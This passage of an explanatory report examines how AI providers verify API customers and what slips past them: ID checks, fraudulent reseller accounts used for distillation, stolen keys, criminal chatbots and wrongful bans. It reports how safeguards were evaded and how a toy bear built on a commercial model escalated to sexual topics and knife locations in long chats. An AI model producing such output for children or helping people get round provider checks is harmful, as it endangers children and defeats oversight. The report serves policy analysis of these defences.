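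Under the first rule, one person could verify four or five organisations in a year. Someone with only their own passport would have needed almost five years to verify 20. Now they need 20 people, each with a suitable ID. That is a real obstacle for someone working alone, including a developer who wants to return after a ban. It makes little difference to a group that can pay 20 people to verify, because such a group never had to wait 90 days.

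The new limit also affects honest people with more than one business. In 2025 a developer in the o3 thread verified a personal account and then couldn't verify the company account, which needed the newer models. An OpenAI employee advised using another ID or waiting 90 days. Under the current rule, waiting wouldn't help. A larger company can ask a different owner to verify, but the sole owner of two companies has nobody else to ask. An employee who verifies an organisation and then changes jobs could have the same problem, and OpenAI's guide describes no way to transfer a verification.

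### What an ID does not establish

A successful check gives OpenAI good evidence that a document is real and that its holder's face matches the photo. It also helps OpenAI recognise the same person in a later attempt. The business check adds evidence that a company with the stated name exists in official records.

However, neither check establishes who controls the company. A bank has to identify the beneficial owner, but OpenAI asks only for an account owner with authority to complete the form, who might be an office manager.

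An ID also doesn't show what a customer plans to do with the API. Aleksandr Kogan, whose quiz supplied Cambridge Analytica with Facebook data, used his real name and would have passed an identity check. OpenAI now asks some businesses about their intended use, but a developer can lie on the form or change plans later.

OpenAI also does not know who uses the account after the check. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that criminals can hijack the login of someone who has already passed. She said that trusting a "front-door lock" gives a provider a false sense of security, and she wanted companies to monitor every interaction with the model. OpenAI has since addressed part of this problem by requiring a physical security key at login for its most advanced cybersecurity models from September 2026, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory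 For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*.

### The missing pass rate

OpenAI's guide doesn't report how many organisations have applied, how many failed, or how many of those that failed were misusers. The closest published figure is Persona's claim that OpenAI automatically screens over 99% of users. That figure refers to the sanctions check at sign-up, which takes 18 milliseconds and requires no document, so it isn't the pass rate for people who submit an ID.

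The same case study illustrates the tradeoff between refusing legitimate customers and missing misusers. Sanctions lists contain common names, so a loose matching rule flags many innocent people who share them. Persona helped OpenAI adjust the rules, for instance on partial names and incomplete birth dates, which reduced matches by over 40%. Since hardly any users are on a sanctions list, most of the discarded matches were probably false, but Persona doesn't report whether the stricter rules missed any sanctioned people.

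### Developers who fail

The check can be quick when a customer's documents are in order. Anthropic, which uses Persona for a similar check, estimated in June 2026 that its check typically takes under five minutes.

OpenAI accepts IDs only from countries and territories on its list. It accepts residence permits and work authorisation cards, which may help a refugee without a passport or a developer who has moved from an unsupported country. It doesn't accept temporary paper licences or expired documents.

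Some failures in 2025 were technical. In the o3 thread, one developer's phone camera was partly broken, and the session expired before they could finish. The process offered no webcam option, and the button that should have produced a new link returned the old one. In *Unable to reset the verification link*, a developer reported being stuck for over a month and using a personal account for work, with unexpected charges.

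Other developers made a mistake and couldn't correct it. One, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical ID. According to the reply, a rejected attempt could make an organisation ineligible to try again.

Refusals without a reason frustrated some developers. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, Mike L (2025) wrote that Persona confirmed his documents on August 8, but OpenAI still denied him access and didn't let him retry. He said he was switching to competitors to keep his projects going. The two results are consistent, because Persona had checked his identity and OpenAI had made a separate decision about his organisation. But he had no way to find out whether OpenAI suspected him of something or had made an error.

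Another developer in the o3 thread blamed his rejection on having aged in the 12 years since his ID photo. He had agreed to share his company's data with OpenAI in return for free use of certain models, then found that he couldn't use them without verification. An employee looked up the organisation and replied that OpenAI had approved it on August 11.

These posts show that such failures happened, but not how often. By October 2025, five complaint threads listed beneath a post by dalisoft (2025) had 170 replies and about 16,600 views in total. Some replies came from OpenAI staff or from the same people posting repeatedly, and developers who passed had little reason to post.

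OpenAI now says that it can't manually override a verification result or give details about a decision. It may have a good reason to withhold details, since an explanation could show someone who wants to misuse the API what to change. Its refusal to reconsider results is harder to defend. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned about 11% of the account bans that users appealed. Bans and document checks are different decisions, but this rate suggests that reviewing decisions can uncover a fair number of mistakes.

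OpenAI customers who aren't approved can keep their existing access, so a company with a working product on an older model doesn't have to shut it down. This makes a failed check much less serious than a terminated App Store account or a listing on Mastercard's database of terminated merchants.

But existing access becomes less valuable as rivals adopt better models, and it doesn't help a start-up whose product needs a feature it has never been able to use. One developer in the o3 thread complained that days mattered to small businesses racing to release new uses. The rule also has a security drawback, since an organisation that OpenAI considers too risky for its newest models can keep using the older ones unless OpenAI bans it separately.

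### Anthropic's version

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026, and Business Today (2026) reported an immediate backlash on social media. The first version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* covered only individuals. In it, Anthropic said it was verifying identities to prevent abuse, enforce policies and meet legal obligations.

Anthropic revised its privacy policy in June, effective July 8. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that the policy adds a new category of data, facial geometry templates, which are numerical descriptions of a face. Illinois law protects such data as biometric information.

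An Anthropic spokesperson said the change applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Such a request is easier to justify than a check on everyone, but someone flagged by mistake may have to hand over a face scan to correct the error. The Miami Herald pointed out that Anthropic's own wording was broader, because it also allowed ID requests during "routine platform integrity checks".

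At that stage Anthropic's identity requirement didn't apply to API customers or business plans, according to the news site The State of AI. By November Anthropic had extended the process to organisations, which must provide a legal name, address, business registration number and a representative's photo ID. Anthropic requests these for "certain capabilities", which it doesn't specify in its guide, so an ordinary API customer may never be asked for them.

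Anthropic is more forgiving than OpenAI when a check fails. Users get several attempts, and if those don't work, they can use a help form to ask Anthropic to look into the problem.

### Face scans held by a contractor

Persona stores the ID images and selfies of people who verify with Anthropic. Anthropic can view them, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them to its own systems. OpenAI can apparently also retrieve the images of people who verify with it. A developer found that Persona's software lets its clients request a person's government ID, and objected in the thread *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification* that people verifying wouldn't expect this.

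In February 2026, three security researchers found readable source code for Persona's website on a publicly accessible test server. Gioino (2026) reports in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* that the code listed 269 possible checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for negative news coverage in categories such as terrorism and espionage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that these were options and that a client wouldn't necessarily need them all. The list therefore doesn't show which checks are run on developers who verify with OpenAI.

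The code had been exposed for 12 days. Persona took the server offline 24 minutes after its security team learned of the exposure. In *Post-incident review*, Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, said that the server held no customer data and that browsers already download the same code in a less readable form. Harris conceded that the company had no clear policy for test servers and had thought too little about how the exposure would look to outsiders. An engineer had named the server "onyx" after a Pokémon, and the name led people to connect it with an unrelated product that US immigration authorities had used.

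The researchers also asked how long Persona keeps biometric data. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that OpenAI had stated one year, while the code allowed up to three. Both can be true if three years is only the maximum a client can choose, but a developer can't easily check which period applies.

In a more serious incident in 2025, hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of the chat platform Discord, who had submitted them to prove their age. Discord said the breach was at 5CA, an outside service provider, and affected only people who had contacted Discord's customer support or trust and safety teams. Persona wasn't involved, and Discord's brief trial with it came later. An appeals process can therefore create a new risk if it gives more people copies of the documents. Anthropic leaves the images with Persona, which avoids some of that copying but concentrates the risk in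 a firm that also serves OpenAI, LinkedIn and Roblox. A leak of face images is also harder to remedy than a leak of passwords, because users can't change their faces.

### Google and xAI ask for less

Google mostly relies on payment history. According to its *Billing* guide for the Gemini API, a new customer who links a billing account can spend up to $250 a month. The limit rises to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment, and to at least $20,000 after $1,000 in payments and 30 days.

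These limits slow down anyone who wants to extract huge amounts of text, though a person with 100 new accounts could still spend $25,000 in a month. They don't stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer. A payment card gives Google some indirect identification, since a bank has usually checked the cardholder, but the card could be stolen.

Google asks for a photo ID and proof of payment "on rare occasions", when it sees suspicious activity in a billing account, according to Google Cloud's *Verify Your Payment Information*. Projects keep running during the check, but Google may suspend an account that misses the deadline. In *Gemini API blocked because AI Studio identity verification is pending (Hackathon Deadline)*, a developer blamed their loss of access on an unfinished identity check. According to the error message, the account had run out of prepaid credit, so the check may not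 have been the cause.

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, asked for even less in May 2026. Developers could sign up with an email address or an account on X and buy credits in advance, and xAI described no ID check in its account and billing instructions. It even let people create several accounts with the same email address by using different sign-in methods. New customers gave a name and a short description of their intended use, according to Apideck's *How to Get Your Grok (XAI) API Key*, but got access within minutes and without manual approval. xAI stored requests and answers for 30 days in case it needed to investigate abuse, so it could look for misuse after granting access.

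A developer who fails OpenAI's identity check, or doesn't want to send Persona a face scan, can buy access to a different model the same day, and so can someone who intends to misuse it.

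## Fraudulent accounts, resellers and stolen keys

People whom a provider won't serve can still reach its models through accounts in false names, through resellers, or with keys stolen from paying customers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, yet on February 23, 2026 it reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese AI laboratories had had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

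The laboratories were distilling Claude to train their own models. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects to rivals distilling Claude, partly because it lets them copy expensive work and partly because the copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards.

### How Anthropic found the laboratories

Each account averaged only about 700 exchanges, and a typical prompt looked harmless. One such prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of this kind of prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests.

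To work out who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

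Anthropic describes this evidence but hasn't published the underlying records. It also has a stake in the matter, because it supports US limits on chip exports to China and argues that Chinese laboratories' progress depends in significant part on abilities taken from American models. The traffic is good evidence that the laboratories tried to copy Claude, but it doesn't measure how much their models improved as a result.

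### A rule about owners

Anthropic had tightened its rules five months earlier. Its terms already barred use from China and certain other places, but Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from those places kept getting access, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report on the growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore.

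Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that Anthropic's new rule covers any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, wherever it operates. The rule would exclude a majority Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that only wants to summarise invoices. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel Chinese-owned firms to share data or help the intelligence services. According to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), this is the first ownership-based ban that a major US AI company has publicly announced, and it could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

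A provider can't enforce an ownership rule with ordinary account checks, because an internet address and a payment card give some indication of where a customer is, but not of who owns the company. The laboratories mostly bought access from proxy services rather than applying under their own names. These resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Anthropic did not begin asking Claude users for identity documents until April 2026.

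The proxy services most often gained access through Anthropic's programmes for education, security research and start-ups. Anthropic has since strengthened verification for all three. Some of the people these programmes are meant to help, such as students and start-up founders, may have trouble producing the extra paperwork.

### Larger campaigns after the first bans

The distillation continued after the bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gives counts for five of them.

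| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | none reported | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | none reported | over 400,000 in 20 days |
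| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |

The later figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the figures cover different periods, but Anthropic's first round of bans didn't deter the laboratories. Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts and quickly moved its traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned them.

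Usage limits on each account wouldn't have stopped all of this. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Anthropic therefore now tries to identify accounts run by the same organisation and act against them together. It also demands identity documents from the holders of accounts that show signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans the accounts if they don't provide them.

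Moonshot's requests came from its own customers, who believed they were using its Kimi model. The company was passing their questions to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. DeepSeek did the same to some of its customers. One Moonshot customer was analysing camera records of a single person's movements in Chengdu. Anthropic was answering people it had never agreed to serve, and they did not know that an American company was receiving their data.

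Zhipu's campaign is direct evidence that safeguards on one model can displace misuse to others. Zhipu first targeted the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. When Fable's safeguards got in the way, Zhipu's staff continued with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

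### Researchers who buy from resellers

Resellers also serve people with ordinary purposes. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access in places the provider excludes, use their own credentials, and don't disclose where their access comes from.

The researchers began with papers with public code from two 2024 AI conferences. Of 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 relied on at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same services, and repeated this until they found no new ones. They ended up with 17 services and 187 papers, including 116 accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the services, and four services had closed by the time of writing.

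The researchers tested three popular services by requesting eight models from each, including GPT-5 and several versions of Gemini, for 24 combinations in all. To identify the model actually answering, they used fingerprinting, which compares its answers to a set of test questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. In tests on known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases, so such errors would explain about one of the 11.

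But the 46% includes more than cheap substitutions. Six of the mismatches were with clearly weaker models, such as a small open-weight model in place of GPT-5. Four were with a newer or larger model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Those four seem unlikely to be attempts to cheat customers, although one service charged about seven times the official price while apparently supplying the successor to the requested model. The three services were chosen partly for their popularity, so the figure may not hold for the other 14.

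The fingerprint test indicated that all three services supplied the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through them, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services turned off or reduced the model's extended reasoning to save money. Customers who paid more didn't reliably get better service.

Most of the papers' authors worked at institutions in places such as China, where providers restrict access. Nearly a quarter of the API-using projects in the initial sample relied on these services, so regional bans probably turn away a lot of legitimate research. Some researchers also use the services because they can't afford official prices or lack an accepted way to pay. Anthropic has similar evidence from its own traffic. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of what it calls adversarial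 states, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses.

A regional ban can also help the distillers by pushing these researchers towards resellers. At least one proxy network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make the distillation harder to detect. Some resellers save and sell their customers' conversations, and the Chinese company SenseTime used transcripts bought this way in its own distillation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers offer academic pricing, and that co-authors in supported countries run the official queries. Using co-authors would give providers an identifiable customer, but it only helps researchers who have a suitable colleague abroad.

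### Storm-2139 and stolen keys

Some sellers use accounts that belong to real, approved customers. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, but only to customers who meet its eligibility criteria. In late July 2024 it discovered that someone was using customers' API keys to generate prohibited content. According to Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), a group stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and built software that let other people use the keys to make images.

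Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Microsoft, 2025) describes creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users who made images with them. Some were sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented.

The eligibility check could not have stopped this, because each key belonged to a customer who had passed it. Microsoft noticed the thefts because of what people were generating, but content monitoring can miss a stolen key if the output breaks no rules. Three of the seven unnamed users listed in the complaint didn't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. If all the buyers had behaved like those three, Microsoft might have learned of the thefts only when a customer questioned a bill.

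Microsoft sued in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer people to prosecutors. After the seizure, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Microsoft takes the emails as a sign that the lawsuit deterred the group. It certainly alarmed them, but it is unclear from the emails whether anyone stopped.

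Demand for stolen access seems to be growing. SecurityBrief, citing Google research, reports that demand for logins to Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools has risen sharply, and that average prices on underground markets have more than doubled in under a year. Anthropic found that criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters had stolen AI keys in several break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

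### Criminal chatbots

Other sellers package a model as a finished product. The original WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, appeared in June 2023 and ran on an open-source model. According to the security company Rapid7, WormGPT's creator shut it down that August, but other sellers have kept using the name, often for simple products that pass requests to a commercial model. Cato Networks, another security company, traced such tools to xAI's Grok and to Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral (CyberScoop, *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*).

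Google Cloud reports that a similar service, Xanthorox, claimed to have an independent model but relied on commercial APIs. These APIs included Google's Gemini, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. ITPro adds that stolen API keys help keep such services running.

The sellers of these chatbots are downstream developers of a sort, and a provider has some power over them. According to The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*, xAI could search its traffic for a chatbot's system prompt and revoke the keys, although one researcher expected xAI and the sellers to keep adapting to each other. No company can monitor or cut off a copy of Mixtral running on a criminal's own computer, yet some sellers still chose commercial models. Those models were probably better or easier to run, so losing access to them would have been a setback for the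 sellers.

### Sign-up or monitoring?

In all these cases, someone discovered the misuse after the account was open. Companies write threat reports about people who got access, not about applicants who gave up when asked for a passport, so these cases don't prove that monitoring catches more than checks at sign-up do.

A fair comparison would need both the number of suspicious applications a provider refused and the number of accounts it later closed. Apple publishes both for its App Store, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to publish the number of refusals. Anthropic's total of banned accounts also doesn't measure how much misuse monitoring found. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban, so some banned accounts may never have sent a harmful request.

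The cases show that monitoring misses some abuse. For Claude.ai, Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that check conversations as they happen, along with reports from users. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio with access to Claude through resellers was running more than 20 dating apps, where over 4,700 AI characters posed as real people and talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. According to Anthropic, the studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. A provider that compared those instructions with a declared purpose of "companion app" would have found nothing wrong.

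OpenAI also relies partly on outside leads. It began investigating a scam operation in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The operation used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams, and to impersonate the police. WhatsApp could notice the victims' side of the operation.

### How often bans are wrong

Anthropic has published ban and appeal figures for two years, starting with its *Platform Security* (2025). *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, an article on the developer site DEV, repeats the figures for the second half of 2025. OpenAI counts the networks it disrupts but doesn't appear to publish comparable account totals.

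| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

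Between the last two periods, the number of overturned bans rose about 25-fold, much faster than the number of bans. Banned users appealed at almost the same rate, but their appeals were more than three times as likely to succeed. The totals are consistent with Anthropic becoming less accurate as it banned more accounts, or with its reviewers becoming more willing to admit mistakes.

Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in those six months, since it overturned that many bans on appeal. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, because operators of fake accounts have little reason to appeal. But the true number could still be higher, because reviewers can uphold wrongful bans, especially if they look at the same evidence that led to the ban.

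A low reversal rate can also hide what happens to honest customers. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 honest customers and 1,000 misusers, so half its bans are wrong. If it then bans a reseller's 20,000 fake accounts, the share of wrongful bans falls below 5%, but 1,000 honest customers have still lost access. Anthropic bans networks of this size, so its overall reversal rate is a poor measure of the risk to a real developer.

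Reversal rates also depend on the kind of decision and the appeals process. The European Commission reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million content decisions that EU users appealed through the platforms' own procedures. That rate is far higher than Anthropic's, but the decisions mostly concerned things like removed posts, so it isn't a benchmark for account bans. No AI Lockout, a campaign by people who have lost accounts, complains that ordinary users have only "a form and silence".

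Even a perfectly accurate appeals process would check only whether Anthropic had applied its own rules correctly. If Anthropic bans a university researcher in Shanghai for using Claude from an unsupported region, the ban is correct under those rules and the appeal should fail, even if the researcher only wanted help with a statistics paper.

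## Talking toys and other harmful products from identifiable developers

A developer that uses its own name and pays its own bills can still sell a harmful product. FoloToy sold a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma, which ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, from its own website. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests in which Kumma explained where to find knives and talked about sex at length. OpenAI suspended FoloToy the next day.

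### What Kumma talked about

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025* and tested three, because the fourth couldn't keep an internet connection. They asked each of the three about dangerous household objects, drugs, violence and sex, first in short exchanges and then in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

In its default setting, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. It suggested looking for knives in a kitchen drawer or a knife block, and added that it was important to ask an adult for help. When asked about drugs or sex early in a conversation, it usually gave a little information and then changed the subject, but its safeguards broke down in longer conversations. When a researcher mentioned "kink", Kumma listed several varieties and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations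 it brought up sexual role-play between teachers and students unprompted. The researchers thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions, but they were surprised that the bear tended to escalate. In August of that year, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

The other two toys did better. Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio (no relation to xAI's model), refused most of the questions. Miko 3, a small robot, usually suggested asking a grown-up. It also kept almost no memory between questions, so a conversation had little chance to drift. Curio's privacy terms list OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so the rocket may have used the same supplier as Kumma. If it did, the difference probably came from what each toymaker added to the model.

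Kumma gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match while running a model from Mistral, not OpenAI's. The researchers had used FoloToy's web page to switch the bear's model. A provider's approval of Kumma would have covered only one of the models an owner could choose.

### Suspended and back on sale

PIRG seems to have noticed the problem first. Before publishing, it asked OpenAI about children's products in general, and OpenAI replied that it required developers to keep minors safe and monitored its services for violations. OpenAI has not said that this monitoring flagged Kumma, or how long the bear had run on its models.

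According to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), OpenAI based the suspension on its rule against exploiting, endangering or sexualising anyone under 18. It did not disclose the terms. FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys, but Kumma was back within a month, so losing OpenAI's models cost the company a few weeks of sales at most. AFP found a statement on FoloToy's website that the bear now used Coze, a platform that the Chinese company ByteDance owns.

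Kumma was safer when it came back, though. Combs (2025) reported that FoloToy had made changes after an internal safety audit. By mid-December PIRG found that Kumma no longer explained matches or kink, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, an Ars Technica article. When PIRG tested seven chatbot toys the following autumn, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The suspension may have helped, but the bad publicity, the audit and the change of model all came within the same few weeks.

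Publicity had less effect on the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which is marketed for children as young as three. PIRG found it giving sexually explicit answers in December 2025, and its maker promised a rigorous review. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the bunny failed safety tests again in November 2026, as did a $120 panda from GoLabs that gave researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives.

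It is also uncertain whether FoloToy stayed off OpenAI's models. In March 2026 the company was still advertising access to GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that the ban remained in force. In *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore lists some possible explanations: FoloToy's claim was false, it had opened an account under another name, or it was using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. It could also have bought access from a reseller. OpenAI didn't clarify which explanation was correct.

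### Which check would have caught it?

FoloToy would almost certainly have passed an identity check, because it is a real company with a real shop. Its bear, Kumma, shipped from China, which OpenAI doesn't serve, so a check on the company's location might have prompted some questions, but not about what the bear said to children.

A product review had a much better chance of catching these problems. The answer about knives came in reply to one direct question, so a reviewer with a list of obvious questions could have found it in minutes. PIRG's R.J. Cross said in Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* that toymakers could easily have spotted many of the faults if they had looked harder. The sexual content would have taken longer to find. A reviewer who spent 12 minutes on Kumma, the average for an app review at Apple's App Store in 2021, might only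 have seen the toy politely change the subject.

OpenAI could also have caught Kumma by monitoring, but only with some knowledge of the product. Adults may discuss kink with a chatbot, so a classifier that checks only the words could reasonably let the conversation pass. The conversation was unacceptable because the chatbot was in a teddy bear. FoloToy's instructions to the model, which OpenAI received, presumably showed that the model was playing a toy.

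### Applying as a toy company

PIRG applied to five providers for developer access and reported the results in March 2026. It used the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address, a credit card and a ticked box accepting the terms. Only Anthropic asked what the applicant meant to build and whether it was for minors.

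PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, an NBC News story, reports that one of the three was Anthropic's. Anthropic's questions didn't stop PIRG, but they may still be useful, because a false answer would give Anthropic a reason to act later. Cross told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children.

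PIRG applied only once to each provider, unlike the researchers who emailed thousands of banks, so its results can't give a catch rate. PIRG also never sold a toy, so a provider that accepts almost anyone at first and checks more closely once a product has thousands of users would fail the test, even if its later checks were good. But the company's name included "AI Toy", which an automated search of new accounts could have found at almost no cost.

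The providers' written rules differ more than their sign-up pages do. OpenAI allows children's products if the developer protects the children. Anthropic sets a minimum age of 18 for its own chatbot but lets developers offer modified versions to minors, according to NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex and issue Chinese Communist Party talking*. Google's rule is the strictest. It bars developers from using Gemini in products for under-18s, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose makers claimed to use it. One of the brands was Miko, and Murray and colleagues had earlier noticed a case study published by Google that seemed to imply Gemini helped provide the safeguards in Miko's products. Google may have agreed separate terms with Miko, but a small developer who obeyed the published rule would have stayed out of a market where one of Google's featured customers was selling.

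### A rifle and a presidential candidate

In January 2025, videos spread online showing a rifle on a motorised mount that aimed and fired when its builder spoke to it. The builder, an engineer who posted as STS 3D, had connected it to OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets software hold a spoken conversation with a model. OpenAI's policies forbid using its services to develop or use weapons, and the company ended the builder's access. It told Futurism that it had identified the violation and contacted the developer before the reporter asked. It didn't say how long the rig had been running, or whether its staff had discovered it through API traffic or the online videos.

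An ID check would have given OpenAI the builder's legal name, which might have deterred the builder but wouldn't have revealed the project. Prior review would probably have missed it too, since even OpenAI's old GPT-3 rules didn't require approval for an application that served only its builder. Monitoring had the best chance of detecting it, because spoken orders to open fire and the aiming commands the model returned stand out from ordinary traffic.

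The candidate chatbot, Dean.Bot, came a year earlier. It imitated Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination, and answered voters' questions on a website. The start-up Delphi built it for a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on an election if it stays independent of the candidate. OpenAI's policies banned political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. The Washington Post wrote about the super PAC and its bot on January 18, 2024, and OpenAI suspended Delphi's account the next day, four days before the New Hampshire primary. The bot had been public for only a short time, and OpenAI had again acted after a newspaper report.

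Almost any review of Dean.Bot itself would have stopped it, because the product clearly broke the rules. A review of Delphi might not have, because Delphi's business was making digital copies of people, and a provider that approved the company would not have known whom it would copy next. Checking Delphi's identity would have had the same weakness, with the added problem that the super PAC was Delphi's customer, not OpenAI's. When the Post asked about OpenAI's rules, one of the super PAC's founders said the group had asked Delphi to use open-source models instead.

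### What developers have to do now

Providers don't generally approve products before launch, so they rely on developers to make them safe. OpenAI offers a free moderation tool that checks text for harmful content, and recommends that developers attack their own product before release, for example by trying to push it off topic. It also advises having a person review the model's output where possible and giving users an easy way to report problems to a human. PIRG couldn't establish whether toymakers were required to use OpenAI's detection tools, or whether they used them.

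Some of this advice fits a talking toy badly. Nobody can approve each sentence before a bear says it. OpenAI suggests that choosing answers from a list the developer has already checked can be safer than generating new ones, and that is how Mattel's Hello Barbie worked in 2015, with thousands of lines by human writers. A toy like that can't improvise about sex, but it can't hold a free conversation either, which is what people now buy AI toys for. (Hello Barbie had other troubles, and Mattel withdrew it after a backlash over privacy and hacking.)

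OpenAI's optional end-user identifiers don't help much with talking toys. A child who asks a toy bear about matches isn't misusing it, and blocking that child's identifier wouldn't stop other bears from giving the same answer.

A developer's duty to know its users matters more for toys, because the right answer to a question depends on the child's age. PIRG could set the user's age to five on Curio's rocket and on Miko 3, but FoloToy's Kumma had no age setting. FoloToy would have had to ask for the child's age, since a parent's login or credit card doesn't show whether the child is four or fourteen.

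FoloToy could ignore all of this until a consumer group bought its bear. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had raised the question of responsibility earlier. Its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) asked the FTC to examine products that other companies had built on OpenAI's API as well as OpenAI's own.

### The cost of reviewing products

Testing a talking product takes time because the worst answers may come after half an hour of conversation. Suppose a reviewer needs two working days, or 16 hours, for each product and works 1,800 hours a year. Reviewing 100,000 products once would take about 890 full-time reviewers, and many of the reviews would soon be out of date as developers changed their products. Reviewers would also spend most of their time on products such as invoice software, and honest developers would have to wait along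 with everyone else.

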